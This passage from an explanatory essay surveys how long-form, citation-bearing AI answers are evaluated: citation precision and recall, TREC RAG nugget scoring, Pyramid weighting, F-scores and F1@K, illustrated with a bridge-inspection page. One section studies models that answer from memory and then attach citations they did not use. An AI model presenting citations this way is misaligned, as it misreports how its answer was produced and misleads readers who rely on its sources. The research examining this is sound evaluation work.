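Under the rules of Liu and colleagues, the first sentence would get no credit because its only citation doesn't fully support it. The same answer would then have a citation precision of 1/2 (0.50) and a citation recall of 1/3 (0.33), so scores from the two schemes are not comparable.

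### Citation recall does not measure coverage

Despite its name, citation recall measures fidelity. Its denominator is the number of sentences on the page, not the number of facts the reader needs, so leaving out a fact can't lower it and can even raise it. Deleting the third sentence in the TREC example would raise weighted recall from 0.50 to 0.75.

A page can score 1.00 on both citation measures and still omit most of the required facts. Page B, the bridge page with only two claims, would score 1.00 on both if it cited the inspection report for each claim, but it would lack eight of the ten required facts.

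Gao and colleagues tested a similar shortcut, copying the first two sentences of the top search result and citing that result. The copied text scored 98.7% on both citation measures but contained only 18.9% of the expected short answers. ChatGPT's answers contained 40.4% of them, with a citation recall of 73.6%.

### Support scores at TREC 2025

For the 2025 track, systems answered long, many-sided questions in at most 400 words and listed the citations for each sentence. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, report support scores for 17 of the questions. NIST's assessors produced one set, and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, produced the other. The table shows a selection of the submitted runs, each a full set of answers from one system:

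| Run | Precision, people | Recall, people | Precision, model | Recall, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no-llm-refined | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| cru-ablR | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| bm25-rz7b-2025a | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| gpt41 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| grilllab-gpt45-gen | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| hltcoe-gpt5.searcher | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Kun-Third | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

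Upadhyay and colleagues consider the model a reliable substitute for human judges when ranking runs. But its precision scores were higher than those from human judges, by amounts that varied widely between runs. The difference was about 0.05 for grilllab-gpt45-gen and 0.27 for hltcoe-gpt5.searcher, which reversed their order. A comparison of two systems could therefore depend on the choice of judge.

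The run with the best support scores, no-llm-refined, had the lowest coverage of essential facts among the 20 runs that people scored for coverage, at 0.06. Kun-Third had the highest, at 0.39.

As in 2024, the judges looked only at the first citation of each sentence. Thakur and colleagues explain that systems in the 2024 track could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, too many for people to read within the budget. The organisers preferred to spend the money on covering more questions.

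A sentence that needs two sources, like the one about cycling, can therefore earn only half a point. This also means that useless citations after the first don't lower the score, although Thakur and colleagues intended precision to penalize overcitation.

With one judged citation per sentence, the two scores are also closely tied. For any answer with at least one citation,

weighted recall = weighted precision × (share of sentences with a citation)

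In the three-sentence example, recall is 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.50. If every sentence has a citation, precision and recall are identical, as they are for nine of the ten runs with the highest recall in the human evaluation. For grilllab-gpt45-gen, dividing recall by precision (0.31/0.51) suggests that only about 60% of the sentences had a citation.

### Links that do not open

A checker can't judge a citation if it can't open the cited page, which may be missing, behind a paywall or closed to automated visitors. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) records this in a separate score, Link Works, which is 0 for a missing page, a refused request or a timeout. The score shows only whether the evaluator's software could reach the page. It doesn't measure whether the page supports the claim or whether a reader with a subscription could open it.

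*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that a judge marked 2.74% of 6,852 citations as unverifiable. In at least 23.9% of those cases, the judge's explanation mentioned refused access, such as a publisher's site blocking the request. The real share may be higher, because a judge can hit a paywall without mentioning it.

A dead link also doesn't prove that the model invented the address. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) describes a citation to a government website that had since shut down. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that 25% of web pages from 2013 to 2023 are no longer accessible. The paper looks up dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of past versions of web pages, to tell links that once worked from invented ones. An archived copy shows that the page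 once existed. A missing copy is weaker evidence that the address was invented, because the archive doesn't hold every page.

Links that won't open should have their own verdict, since a failed download neither supports nor contradicts the claim. Suppose a page has 100 citations, of which 80 support their sentences, 10 don't, and 10 won't open. Citation precision is 80/90, or 0.89, if the links that won't open are excluded, and 80/100, or 0.80, if they count as failures. The first figure describes the citations that the evaluator could test, and the second is closer to what a reader would experience. Evaluators should ideally publish both, and save a copy of each cited page when the system uses it so that later checks use the same text.

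### Sentences without a citation of their own

Writers often put one citation at the end of a paragraph to cover everything in it. Scoring each sentence separately penalizes this, because only the last sentence counts as cited. Suppose page A has four sentences and cites the inspection report once, after the last one. That sentence gives the traffic figure, which is not in the report, and the other three have no citation, so citation recall is 0/4. If the evaluator applies the citation to the whole paragraph, recall is 2/4, because the report supports two of the sentences. This equals page A's precision by sentence.

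Liu and colleagues recognised that it is often unclear how much text a citation covers, but they counted only the citations inside each sentence. The simplest solution is to make the system attach citations to every sentence, as TREC does. For existing pages, an evaluator could treat a citation as covering all the text back to the previous citation or the start of the paragraph. This can give the writer too much credit, so the evaluator should report how many sentences depend on this rule.

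Some sentences need no citation. Liu and colleagues excuse very few, mainly questions to the user and statements a system makes about itself. They want a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. TREC is stricter and gives no points to any sentence without a citation. This can penalize an opening sentence that only introduces the topic, or a closing one that repeats cited facts. For a report to a council official, it seems reasonable to excuse those sentences if they add no new facts and the evaluator sets the rule before scoring.

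Citations can also be in the wrong place within a sentence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about how long Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer has five citations for the words "novel" and "the choice", but none for the length of the coma, three months. A precision score that averages over all citations could reward the five easy ones.

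### Citations added to remembered claims

A model can answer from what it learned in training and then look for a document to cite. If the document supports the answer, the citation is correct, even though the model didn't use the document to answer. Wallat and colleagues call this "post-rationalization". They call a citation "faithful" only if the document both supports the statement and influenced what the model wrote. "Faithful" can also mean only that a page agrees with its source.

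A model may have learned from its training data that Berlin is the capital of Germany and still cite a document that confirms it. The sentence and citation look the same whether or not the model used the document. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) concludes that detecting the difference requires looking inside the model. An alternative is to change the documents and see how the model responds.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, which Cohere designed to write from documents. They added short phrases that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to other documents without any supporting facts. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, and in 55% to 57% when it was already relevant to the question. This shows that the model sometimes matched words instead of evidence. But their conclusion that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness goes too far,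 because that figure comes from documents altered to attract a citation.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used a more direct test. They replaced a value in the retrieved passages, usually a date, with a false one and asked the question again. If the model gave the false value, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had relied on memory. Across six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers the test could classify came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these remembered claims still had a citation.

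How often a model's memory overrides a conflicting passage depends on how believable the passage's false date is. For Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, the rate was 8.5% when the date was off by 2 to 5 years and 17.6% when it was off by 120 to 200 years. These rates don't measure how often a model relies on memory when the passage agrees with it.

Abbas and colleagues also found that entailment models could not distinguish remembered claims from the others. On one model's answers, a check against the cited passage had an AUROC of 0.53, which is close to chance. They argue that this is unavoidable because a model working from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is true in ordinary use, but it doesn't explain this result, because the experiment had removed the original value from every passage. The cited passage therefore never contained the remembered date, and a better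 checker should have caught the mismatch.

Some systems add all their citations after writing the answer. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) counts 22 studies of this approach and 73 of systems that retrieve documents first. In ALCE's test, ChatGPT wrote answers from memory, and a search program then found the closest passage for each sentence. These answers covered 38.3% of the expected short answers, compared with 40.4% when ChatGPT wrote from retrieved passages. But citation recall was 26.7%, compared with 73.6%, often because no passage closely matched what the model had written.

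A correct citation helps the reader even if the model added it after writing the sentence, because the reader can open the document and confirm the claim. It should therefore count towards citation precision. However, a system that adds citations afterwards may repeat an outdated fact when the document has a newer one. An evaluator can test for this by changing a few facts in a copy of the source and having the system write the page again from that copy. The test matters most for well-known subjects, since a model is unlikely to remember anything about a new inspection report on a local bridge.

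## Measuring what the document leaves out

To measure recall, someone first has to list the facts the page should contain, and whoever writes that list has a lot of control over the score. Finding false claims doesn't require such a list, because a checker can compare the page with the source.

The bridge example has used a fixed list of ten facts, which gives page A a recall of 0.50. A safety engineer might instead list only the crack, the bearings, the soil loss at the pier, the weight limit and the repair deadline. Page A covers three of those five, for a recall of 0.60. The council's finance officer might list the repair deadline, the cost, the lane closure and the date of the next inspection. Page A gets none of those right, so its recall is zero.

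When the source is a complete table of data, such as the lap times of a race, a program can generate the list of facts the document should include. For most other sources, a person or a model has to choose the facts. Some measures use a target number of facts instead of a list.

### Facts that several people include

One way to decide what a document should include is to see what people put in their own summaries. In 2001, NIST began evaluating automatic summaries by having judges check how much of a human summary each one covered. Mayfield and colleagues recount that Harman and Over found marked differences between summaries by different people, and that the judges also disagreed about how much a system had covered. A system's score could therefore depend on whose summary the judges used.

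Nenkova and Passonneau proposed the Pyramid method in 2004 to deal with this. Evaluators collect several human summaries of the same material and break them into "summary content units", which are facts that the summaries may word differently. Each fact's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown later wrote in *The Pyramid Method* that summaries with different content can be equally good, and that the weights allow for this.

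Suppose four people at the council each write a short summary of the inspection report:

| Required fact | Summaries that include it | Covered by page A |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inspection on 12 May 2026 | 2 | yes |
| 2. Poor overall condition | 4 | yes |
| 3. Crack in the north girder | 4 | yes |
| 4. Two of four bearings corroded | 3 | yes |
| 5. Soil washed away from the east pier | 3 | no |
| 6. Weight limit of 18 tonnes | 4 | yes |
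| 7. Bearings need replacing by the end of 2026 | 3 | no |
| 8. Repairs cost about £400,000 | 4 | no |
| 9. One lane closes during repairs | 2 | no |
| 10. Next inspection in May 2027 | 1 | no |

Plain recall, the share of required facts covered, ignores the weights. Weighted recall uses them:

weighted recall = (total weight of the facts covered) / (total weight of all required facts)

Page A has a weighted recall of 17/30 = 0.57 and a plain recall of 0.50. The weighted score is higher because page A covers three of the four facts that everyone included.

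Counting how many summaries mention each fact takes several people's time for every source, and a fact that many people mention isn't always the most important one. Only three of the four people mentioned the soil loss at the east pier, though it could be the most dangerous fault in the bridge.

### Nuggets and strict vital recall

At TREC, a single assessor usually writes the list. The method dates from the 2003 question-answering track, which called each fact on the list a "nugget". A nugget has to be specific enough for the assessor to decide whether an answer contains it. The assessor also marks each nugget "vital" if a good answer must include it, or "okay" if it is worth having but not essential.

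Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, brought this method to the 2024 RAG track. Their main score is

strict vital recall = (vital nuggets that the answer fully states) / (all vital nuggets)

"Strict" means that a partly stated nugget gets no credit. If page A said only that some bearings had corroded, without giving the number, it would get no credit for fact 4. Pradeep and colleagues also report a strict score over all the nuggets, which *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) uses to measure recall.

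Page A covers three of the four facts that appear in every summary. If the council treats those four as vital, the page's strict vital recall is 0.75. The same page has scored 0.50, 0.57 and 0.75 against the same ten facts, so a recall figure is hard to interpret unless the evaluator says which formula produced it.

None of these formulas distinguishes a wrong fact from a missing one. Page A gives the wrong date, May 2028, for the next inspection, but its recall would be the same if it didn't mention the inspection. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) adds a third kind of nugget to the "must-have" and "should-have" ones. An "avoid" nugget describes something that a good answer should not say, and an answer that says it loses credit. For the bridge, an obvious one would be that 40-tonne lorries can cross safely. "Avoid" nuggets only catch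 errors that somebody anticipated, so they don't replace a precision check.

### Letting a model draft the list

At TREC 2024, an assessor took about two and a half hours to read the relevant documents for a topic and write up to 20 nuggets by hand. To speed this up, Pradeep and colleagues built AutoNuggetizer, which drafts the list with GPT-4o. GPT-4o processes the relevant passages, updating a list of up to 30 short facts as it goes. It then labels each fact vital or okay, and the program keeps the top 20.

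In a second version, assessors edited the model's draft. They received 30 nuggets without importance labels and could add, delete or combine them while looking at the relevant documents. This took about an hour per topic, which suggests that they weren't just approving what the model had written.

Either a person or GPT-4o then compared the nuggets with each answer. One question asked how African rulers contributed to the triangular slave trade. The paper prints five of the automatic nuggets for this question, four of them vital, with GPT-4o's verdicts on one answer. The answer fully stated that the rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans, and that their involvement was crucial to the scale of the trade. It only partly stated that they exchanged slaves for firearms, and didn't mention that they waged wars to capture more. Strict vital recall on these nuggets is 2/4. The paper also prints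 five nuggets from the edited list for the same question. Only one is vital, and the answer contains it, so strict vital recall on that sample is 1/1. The full lists are longer, averaging about 14 to 19 nuggets, but an answer's score can still vary a lot depending on which list is used.

Pradeep and colleagues tested the method on 45 runs and 56 topics. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and falls as more pairs appear in opposite order. With no ties, a tau of 0.80 means that one pair in ten is in opposite order.

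On the 36 topics where assessors edited the draft, the fully automatic ranking had a tau of 0.887 with the ranking based on edited lists and human matching. On the other 20 topics, where people wrote the lists from scratch, tau was 0.727. The smaller number of topics explains part of the drop, since tau was 0.826 on a set of 20 edited topics. The rest may come from anchoring, with the draft influencing what assessors considered important. If so, the agreement with edited lists makes the automatic method look somewhat better than it is.

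The method is much less reliable for a single topic. On the edited topics, tau within each topic averaged only 0.490. When GPT-4o did the matching with lists that people had edited, the average rose to 0.662. It therefore seems sensible to have people edit the lists and a model do the matching, especially since each new system requires more matching but can be scored with the same lists.

The choice of matcher also affects how high the scores are. Using the same edited lists, people judged that answers fully stated 35.6% of the nuggets, while GPT-4o put the figure at 27.2%. GPT-4o used the label "partial support" almost three times as often as people did, and strict scoring gives no credit for that label.

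### Lists with no human input

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DoGMaTiQ*, automate the list completely, using nuggets in the form of questions with accepted answers. Their program works as follows:

1. A language model summarizes each retrieved document and writes one to six question-and-answer pairs from the summary.
2. The program merges questions that ask the same thing. "How tall is the Statue of Liberty?" and "What is the Statue of Liberty's height?" become one nugget, with 93 metres and 305 feet as accepted answers.
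3. A model removes implausible answers and decides whether a report has to give all the remaining answers or just one.
4. A trained classifier scores each nugget on 19 criteria, such as clarity and relevance to the request, and the program keeps the best 20.

Li and colleagues tested DoGMaTiQ on 59 runs from RAGTIME, a TREC 2025 track for reports based on news in four languages. They scored every report twice with the same automatic matcher, first with human nuggets and then with DoGMaTiQ's, and the two rankings had a tau of 0.734. Choosing 20 of the program's candidate nuggets at random lowered tau to 0.591. Choosing the ones that came up most often in the documents, which applies the Pyramid idea to sources instead of summaries, lowered it to 0.541. News stories repeat a lot of background, so frequency in the sources may be a poor guide to what a particular reader needs.

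Agreement with a fully human evaluation was lower, with a tau of 0.505. Using human nuggets with the automatic matcher raised it only to 0.578, so most of the disagreement seems to come from the matching, and fairly little from replacing the human list.

The program can still find different facts from the ones people choose. For a topic on the Murchison meteorite, Li and colleagues paired each of the ten human nuggets with the most similar one from DoGMaTiQ, and only two pairs clearly matched. In one of the others, the assessor asked what the discovery of sugars in the meteorite indicates about the origin of life on Earth, while the automatic question was about the method researchers had used to find the sugars. A report could explain the method well without saying what the sugars indicate about the origin of life.

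Automatic lists also risk circularity, because a list written by one model may give higher scores to reports from a system built on the same model. Ten of the RAGTIME runs came from a system that uses Llama and plans its reports around its own nuggets. When DoGMaTiQ also used Llama, these runs got inflated scores, and tau with the human-nugget ranking fell from 0.734 to 0.319. Circularity may not explain the whole drop, because Llama's nuggets were also less suited to the request than Claude's. It is still safer to write the list with a model from a different family than the ones being tested.

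### Nugget scores at TREC 2025

For the 2025 RAG track, several language models proposed nuggets, GPT-4.1 merged them, and NIST's assessors edited the result for 22 requests. Upadhyay and colleagues report strict vital recall for the submitted runs under four procedures. In the first two, assessors edited the list. In the other two, models wrote it alone, first from documents that people had judged relevant and then from documents that models had judged relevant. Here is a selection of the runs:

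| Run | Edited list, people match | Edited list, model matches | Automatic list, people choose documents | Everything automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| uema2lab_B4 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| combined | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| wingii-v3-gpt | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The 400-word limit on answers may partly explain why even Kun-Third, the best run, fully stated only 39% of the vital nuggets.

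The answers did better on breadth. Upadhyay and colleagues divided each request into smaller topics. For a request about sport and society, these included athletes' pay, inclusion and the influence of business. They counted a topic as covered if the answer fully stated at least one nugget about it. Kun-Third covered 70% of the topics, though its answers left out many of the details that the assessors thought essential.

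The procedure affected scores about as much as the system did. The same answers from LAS-agentic-RAG-agent scored from 0.37 to 0.53, depending on the procedure. Kun-Third scored higher than LAS-agentic-RAG-agent in the first and last columns and lower in the other two. The matching model also gave higher scores than people did this time, adding about 0.1 to each run in the table, whereas GPT-4o had given lower ones than people a year earlier. An evaluator can't assume that a model's matching will err in a particular direction, and has to compare it with human matching on the task at hand.

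### Facts extracted from the source and weighted

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, build the list from retrieved documents and give each fact a continuous weight instead of a label. A language model extracts short facts from the passages, and the program removes duplicates. Another prompt then has a model rate each fact from 1 to 5 on relevance, meaning how directly it answers the request, and on salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The importance of a fact is

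importance = α × (relevance − 1)/4 + β × (salience − 1)/4

where α and β set the balance between the two ratings. If both are 1, a fact with two ratings of 5 has an importance of 2, and a fact with two ratings of 1 has an importance of 0. Weighted recall is then the total importance of the covered facts divided by the total importance of all the facts on the list.

They tested six models on 183 biographies from FActScore, 200 questions from LongFact, which covers 38 topics, and 200 varied writing requests from LongForm. The evidence came from Wikipedia for the biographies and from Google Search for LongFact. The table gives precision (P) and plain recall (R) in per cent:

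| Model | Biographies P | Biographies R | LongFact P | LongFact R | LongForm P | LongForm R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 | 5.0 | 35.9 | 30.3 | 22.7 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.0 | 9.9 | 34.4 | 31.8 | 27.7 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.3 | 3.0 | 36.5 | 34.7 | 20.1 | 4.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.9 | 4.8 | 35.5 | 37.9 | 20.7 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.3 | 9.1 | 38.6 | 42.6 | 33.4 | 7.2 |
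| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.1 | 10.9 | 28.6 | 44.4 | 24.5 | 8.3 |

The figures are probably low mainly because Jafari and colleagues count only the retrieved passages as evidence. If a biography correctly names someone's university but the passages don't mention it, the claim counts as unsupported. The biographies made roughly three claims for every fact on the list, so many of their claims probably had nothing in the passages to match. Unsupported claims far outnumbered contradicted ones, which fits this explanation. The figures therefore don't show that around 90% of what these models write about people is false. In 2023, Min and colleagues found that Wikipedia supported 58% of ChatGPT's claims about the same 183 people, and GPT-4o mini is a newer model.

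The recall figures also depend on how the list was made. The extraction prompt tells the model to choose facts that offer new insights or something unusual, and to avoid general statements. That probably makes the list harder to cover than one a typical reader would write. The models also wrote from memory, without seeing the passages, so these results don't show how much a model would omit from a source it was given.

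Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall. Their table supports this for biographies and LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision. All six are small or dated, and current models could show a different pattern.

Two of their other findings probably depend less on the particular models. Writing more was an inefficient way to raise recall. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o mini about 38, but their recall differed by less than two points, and Gemini had the lowest precision of the six models. The models were also better at covering the few most important facts than the whole list. For a council official, missing the eighth most important fact matters less than missing the first, so recall for the top few facts is useful to report along with recall for the full list.

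### Asking a model what is missing

To improve a page, an evaluator needs to know which facts are missing, and a score alone doesn't show that. Dejl and colleagues compared three detectors that list the missing facts. Each takes the user's question, the source texts and the answer, and sorts the relevant facts in the sources into covered and missing, with recall being the share that is covered.

The entailment detector splits the answer and the sources into claims, removes irrelevant ones and checks which claims follow from which. A source fact is covered if it follows from something in the answer. This method gives detailed results but needs a huge number of comparisons. An answer with 8 claims and sources with 100 relevant facts would need 11,500 under the paper's formula. The question-and-answer detector needs far fewer because it compares only answers to the same question. The third detector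 uses a single prompt to have a language model list what the answer covers and omits.

Dejl and colleagues tested the detectors on answers with known gaps. They used two datasets, WikiContradict and ConflictBank, in which source texts conflict and each answer reflects only some of them. They measured how often a detector's score was consistent with what was known about the answer. The best version of the single prompt, run with Llama 4, averaged 0.85 over the two datasets. The best question-and-answer version averaged 0.81, and the entailment detector did worst with all five models they tried.

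People also read the detectors' lists for 50 answers from WikiContradict. They judged 88% of the single prompt's outputs fully correct, compared with 66% for the question-and-answer detector and 48% for the entailment detector.

The simple prompt is therefore a good first choice, but its lead is less secure than the human check suggests. It did best on WikiContradict, but on ConflictBank, which has long source texts, the question-and-answer detector beat it with three of the five models. When Dejl and colleagues read some of those results, they found that the prompt sometimes listed a fact as missing because the answer had worded it differently. The prompt's accuracy also varied more with the choice of model, with a standard deviation of 0.044 compared with 0.009. For a long inspection report, it would be worth running both detectors and reading the facts they disagree on.

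The two detectors' scores aren't interchangeable either. On 500 questions from a Reddit forum, each with three web texts as sources, gpt-oss-120b's recall was 0.83 when measured with the single prompt and 0.71 with the question-and-answer detector. Dejl and colleagues think this is because the question-and-answer detector produces a longer and more detailed list of facts, which is harder to cover in full.

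All three detectors treat the source texts as reliable. If a source contains a false statement, an answer that correctly leaves it out gets a lower recall score.

### Is importance just a matter of opinion?

Recall arguably measures little more than agreement with whoever wrote the list, and the evidence for this is fairly strong. People summarize the same documents differently, and the human and automatic lists for the Murchison meteorite had only two clear matches out of ten.

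Mayfield and colleagues accept the premise and recommend treating nuggets "as opinion, not fact". They reply that document search has always worked this way. People disagree about which documents are relevant to a request, but evaluators have still been able to tell which search engines are better.

Studies of search support them. Voorhees, in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, had new assessors judge documents again for earlier TREC topics. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated the exercise on a 2019 collection with shorter texts and four grades of relevance:

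| Study | Overlap between assessors | Tau between system rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Voorhees | 0.36 | 0.890 |
| Parry and colleagues | 0.15 | 0.897 |

An overlap of 1 would mean complete agreement, so the assessors disagreed about most of the relevant documents, yet their judgments produced nearly the same ranking of systems. For question answering, NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* gives an average tau of 0.96 between rankings that each rely on one judge per question. This is probably because personal preferences average out. An assessor who cares about costs may help one system on one topic, and an assessor who cares about safety may help another system on the next.

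I find this reply convincing for comparing systems over many topics, as long as their scores aren't close.

Nuggets give weaker evidence than relevance judgments. Tau was 0.727 between automatic and human evaluation at TREC 2024, and 0.734 between human and automatic lists at RAGTIME. A high tau can also come mostly from bad systems that would rank last with any list. Clarke and Dietz, as cited by Li and colleagues, compared human and automatic relevance judgments for 75 systems and found a tau of 0.89 over all of them but only 0.51 over the top 20.

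If a published list of nuggets is reused, developers could also gradually fit their systems to it. Parry and colleagues found that some search models did substantially worse under the new judgments than under the official ones, which suggests that developers had gradually fitted them to the original assessors' opinions. Evaluators therefore need fresh topics from time to time.

The comparison with search doesn't help much with a single page, because one person's preferences can't be averaged out over many topics. A recall of 0.50 for page A means that it covers half of what one person wanted, which is still useful if that person is the official who will decide what to do about the bridge. The official should write the list, or at least edit a model's draft, before reading the page, since anyone who has already read it is likely to list what it contains.

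## Scoring precision and recall together

Page A has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.50. Page B, which makes two claims, has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.20. Each page scores higher on one measure, so anyone who wants to rank them has to decide how much each measure should count.

### What goes wrong with only one score

If a system is scored only on precision, its best strategy is to write just the one claim it is most confident in. Scoring only recall favors writing as much as possible, because wrong claims don't lower the score and an extra claim may match a required fact.

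One run at RAGTIME came close to the first extreme. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) gives automatic scores for reports of up to 2,000 characters. Citations supported 97.1% of this run's sentences, which would have put it first on a leaderboard based on sentence support alone, but its reports stated only 0.9% of the nuggets.

FACTS Grounding guards against such answers by disqualifying evasive ones. This filter is pass-or-fail, so it can't distinguish an answer with half the needed facts from one with all of them.

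### The F-score

The usual way to combine precision (P) and recall (R) is the F-score:

F_β = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The number β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. With β = 1 they count equally, and the result is called F1. For page A, F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.50 / (0.75 + 0.50) = 0.60. For page B it is 2 × 1.00 × 0.20 / (1.00 + 0.20) = 0.33.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. An ordinary average would give page A 0.625 and page B 0.60, almost a tie, even though page B leaves out eight of the ten facts the official needs.

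The choice of β can change which page wins:

| β | Page A | Page B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 1/2 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 1/3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1/4 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

Page B wins only if β is below 1/3. To see what that means, it helps to rewrite the formula in terms of mistakes:

1/F_β = 1 + (E/S + β² × M/C) / (1 + β²)

Here E is the number of errors (claims that the source contradicts or does not support), S the number of supported claims, M the number of required facts that are missing, and C the number covered. If S and C are equal, one omission lowers the score as much as β² errors. An omission therefore counts as much as four errors when β = 2, and a ninth of an error when β = 1/3. For page A, S is 6 and C is 5, so these rates are approximately right for the bridge.

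Anyone who prefers page B therefore has to believe that an error is about nine times as bad as an omission, which is hard to defend when the omissions include a cracked girder. A low β makes more sense when nobody will check the text and readers will also use other sources. A high β suits a first draft for an expert, who will find it easier to delete a wrong claim than to notice a missing fact.

A word-for-word copy of the inspection report still gets an F-score of 1.00, whatever the value of β. That value also doesn't account for how important each error or omission is, so an evaluator who cares more about the weight limit than the opening year has to weight the claims and facts before calculating the score.

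### Averaging over many pages

A system's overall F1 also depends on whether the evaluator averages across pages before or after calculating F1. Suppose one page has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.2, and another has the reverse. Precision and recall both average 0.6, so the F1 calculated from those averages is also 0.6. But each page has an F1 of 0.33, so the average of the page scores is 0.33.

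This explains how an average F1 can be lower than both the average precision and the average recall. In the test by Jafari and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B's biographies had an average precision of 8.0%, an average recall of 5.0% and an average F1 of 4.0%. The RAGTIME run with the best F1 in the mainly human evaluation had a sentence support of 0.550 and a nugget coverage of 0.227. Its published F1, averaged over topics, is 0.145, while F1 computed from the two averages would be 0.32. Published F1 scores are comparable only if the evaluators averaged and computed F1 in the same order.

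### F1@K

F1@K avoids the need for a list of required facts by replacing it with a target number, K. Wei and colleagues introduced it in 2024 along with the LongFact questions and SAFE, which checks the claims in long answers using web search. Marinescu and colleagues set out the formulas for an answer with n claims, S of them supported:

precision = S / n

recall at K = S / K, or 1 if S is greater than K

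F1@K is the harmonic mean (F1) of precision and recall, or 0 if the source supports none of the claims. The paper's example is a short biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty with 14 claims, of which Wikipedia supports 6. Precision is 6/14 = 0.43. With K = 7, recall is 6/7 = 0.86 and F1@K is 0.57.

The result depends heavily on K. As long as S is no greater than K, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (n + K)

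For their main tests on biographies, Marinescu and colleagues set K to 32, the median number of claims per biography. With that K, the Flaherty biography would score 12/46 = 0.26 instead of 0.57.

The short formula also shows that F1@K equals precision when an answer has exactly K claims. Setting K to the typical number of claims in an answer therefore makes F1@K close to precision. In those tests, with Wikipedia as the evidence, average precision and average F1@K differed by at most 0.02 for every checker, so recall added very little to the score.

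Jafari and colleagues call the method brittle because it sets K, the target number of facts, from the models' own answers. The number of facts a good answer needs depends instead on the question and on how much detail the reader wants. If all the models start writing more, K rises and an unchanged answer gets a lower score.

A more basic objection is that K is only a count, so the score doesn't depend on which facts the answer states. With K = 10, a page of ten correct claims about the bridge's history would get a perfect F1@K, even though the official would learn nothing about the bridge's condition. Splitting the same text into more claims also inflates the score. Page A gets 12/18 = 0.67 with its original eight claims and 18/21 = 0.86 with eleven.

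F1@K takes little effort to compute, and it penalizes an answer that stops after one safe claim. Marinescu and colleagues point out that for most open questions it is almost impossible to draw up a definitive list of the facts a long answer should include. F1@K works best as a check against very short answers, and it shouldn't replace a measure of coverage when such a list is available.

### Tests in which the relevant facts are known

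Santillana avoids the problem of the list by using subjects where a program can extract the relevant facts from data. Formula 1 timing data, for example, record every pit stop and tyre change. For a question about a driver's tyre strategy, the program lists the number of stops, the lap of each stop, the tyres used and the finishing position. The model receives the data and explains the decision, and the evaluator compares the model's claims with the list.

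The full dataset has 7,253 decisions from 157 races, with prompts in English, Spanish and Portuguese. Six general-purpose models explained a sample of 207 test decisions. These are the results for two of the languages:

| Model | English precision | English recall | English F1 | Portuguese precision | Portuguese recall | Portuguese F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grok-4.3 | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.858 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
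| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 0.897 | 0.730 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.818 | 0.763 | 0.790 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |
| gpt-5.5 | 0.861 | 0.528 | 0.654 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
| gemini-2.5-pro | 0.824 | 0.469 | 0.598 | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.820 | 0.420 | 0.555 | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |

In Portuguese, grok-4.3 had the highest precision and the lowest F1. Santillana presents this as the main finding, but grok-4.3 led gpt-5.5 on precision by only 0.001 and trailed gemini-2.5-pro on F1 by only 0.009. Claude-sonnet-4-6 is a clearer example, with the lowest precision in Portuguese and by far the highest F1.

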